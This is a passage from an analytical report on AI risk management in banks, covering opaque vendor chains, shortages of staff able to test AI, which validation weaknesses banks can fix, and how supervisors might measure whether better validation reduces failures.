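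Hidden suppliers are a harder problem. APRA found that dependencies on them were often opaque and limited firms' ability to assess performance, bias, resilience and security for themselves. For example, the bank might buy its complaints software from a small company, which rents a language model from a larger one, which runs it on a third company's cloud. The bank has a contract only with the first company and may not know which model processes its customers' letters. If it doesn't know, it can't track the model's retirement dates or read its system card.

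Vendors can also add AI to software that a bank already uses. The banks in MAS's review were exploring contract clauses that require a vendor to announce when it introduces AI, or to get the bank's agreement first. They also surveyed vendors about whether their products contained AI. These steps are sensible, but the surveys depend on vendors answering accurately.

When the ECB asked banks about their dependence on outside providers, three said they had not assessed it for credit scoring, and two said they had not assessed it for fraud detection. The banks may have thought it unimportant because those uses relied mostly on in-house models. Such dependence matters much more with generative AI, which, as Machado pointed out, often comes from a few large providers whose models are not fully transparent to users.

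### A shortage of people who can test AI

Many of the risk and internal audit teams that APRA examined lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI. The gaps were largest for AI agents, automated decisions and AI-written code, and assurance often came after the AI was in use. APRA also found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries and did not examine risks such as unpredictable behavior closely enough.

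Firms told the Bank of England that their second-line teams were cautious about AI, which could slow its deployment. They said a lack of expertise might be one reason for this caution, and another was the wish to demonstrate full compliance with supervisors' expectations. Participants disagreed about whether the level of caution was right.

These accounts are compatible. If a bank has two people who can test language-model systems and 30 systems waiting, it can make the business units wait, or it can let the systems go live and test them later. British firms complained about the delays, and APRA criticized the late testing. Hiring more qualified testers would help with both.

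The heads of model risk at Oliver Wyman's meeting described validating AI outputs as resource-intensive, and wanted clarity on whether the business unit, the model risk team or a specialist unit should do the testing. If experts audited 400 cases a month for each of 30 systems, at five minutes a case, the work would take 1,000 hours a month, or the time of about seven full-time experts. A bank could reduce the work by auditing the less important systems once a quarter.

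MAS was again more positive, writing that banks had given validators the skills and incentives they needed. But in mid-2024 those banks were still at an early stage with generative AI and used it mainly to assist staff, and a validator who is good at testing decision trees may not know how to test an agent. In Europe, Singh and colleagues thought that the second and third lines' oversight of AI might need further development, and Machado wanted more robust challenge from risk management, compliance and internal audit.

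### Which weaknesses can a bank fix?

Most of the weaknesses that supervisors found are within a bank's power to fix, although some take money or a cooperative vendor.

| Weakness | Can the bank fix it? |
|---|---|
| Ratings that contradict policy | Yes, by comparing two documents |
| No numerical limits for monitoring | Yes |
| Checks that are too rare or samples that are too small | Yes, with enough expert time |
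| Lack of skills and tools | Yes, but hiring and training take time |
| Untested exit plans | Usually, unless no substitute exists |
| Contracts without notice or audit rights | Only if the vendor agrees |
| Unknown upstream suppliers | Only if the direct supplier discloses them |
| Unknown training data | No |
| Unexplained inner workings | No |

Vendors' secrecy is therefore not the main cause of these findings. A bank can correct its inventory or set a limit on the miss rate without anyone's permission. But it can't find out what was in the training data by hiring more staff. Compensatory testing, which banks in MAS's review were already exploring in 2024, can reveal only some of the resulting faults.

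Supervisors may be able to get information that a single bank can't. APRA plans to engage with AI suppliers as part of its supervision. According to GAO, the three US banking agencies can examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, as if the banks had done the work themselves. It isn't obvious that this power covers a company that only rents out a general language model. The credit union supervisor has no such power, although credit unions rely on outside companies for much of their AI. When GAO reviewed that supervisor's guidance on model risk, it covered only interest rate models.

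### Does better validation prevent failures?

None of these reviews measured whether firms with better validation had fewer AI failures. GAO's report has the closest thing to a count of failures. From fiscal year 2020 until the report appeared in May 2025, the OCC issued 17 AI-related "matters requiring attention", which are formal findings that a bank has to correct. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took six AI-related enforcement actions from 2020 onward, including one in 2022 against a large bank that had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts using automated fraud detection. Both counts include only problems that regulators found.

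Such a comparison would be difficult even with full access to the records. A bank that audits unflagged complaints will find missed escalations that another bank never notices, so the bank with better validation could easily report more failures.

Serious failures are also too rare for a simple count. Suppose that 10% of banks with weak validation have a serious AI failure in a year, compared with 5% of banks with strong validation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of banks a study would need in each group is about

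$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10\times0.90+0.05\times0.95)}{(0.10-0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

The ECB's 2024 data on innovative technologies covered only 110 large banks in total.

Supervisors could learn more from measuring error rates than from studying disasters. They could ask 20 banks with similar systems to have outside experts, all following the same instructions, reread a random sample of the cases each system left unflagged. They could then check whether banks that already did monthly audits missed fewer serious cases. Differences between the banks' customers and vendors would complicate the result, and with 20 banks the supervisors could detect only a large effect. But even a rough comparison would help a bank decide whether to pay for more validators.
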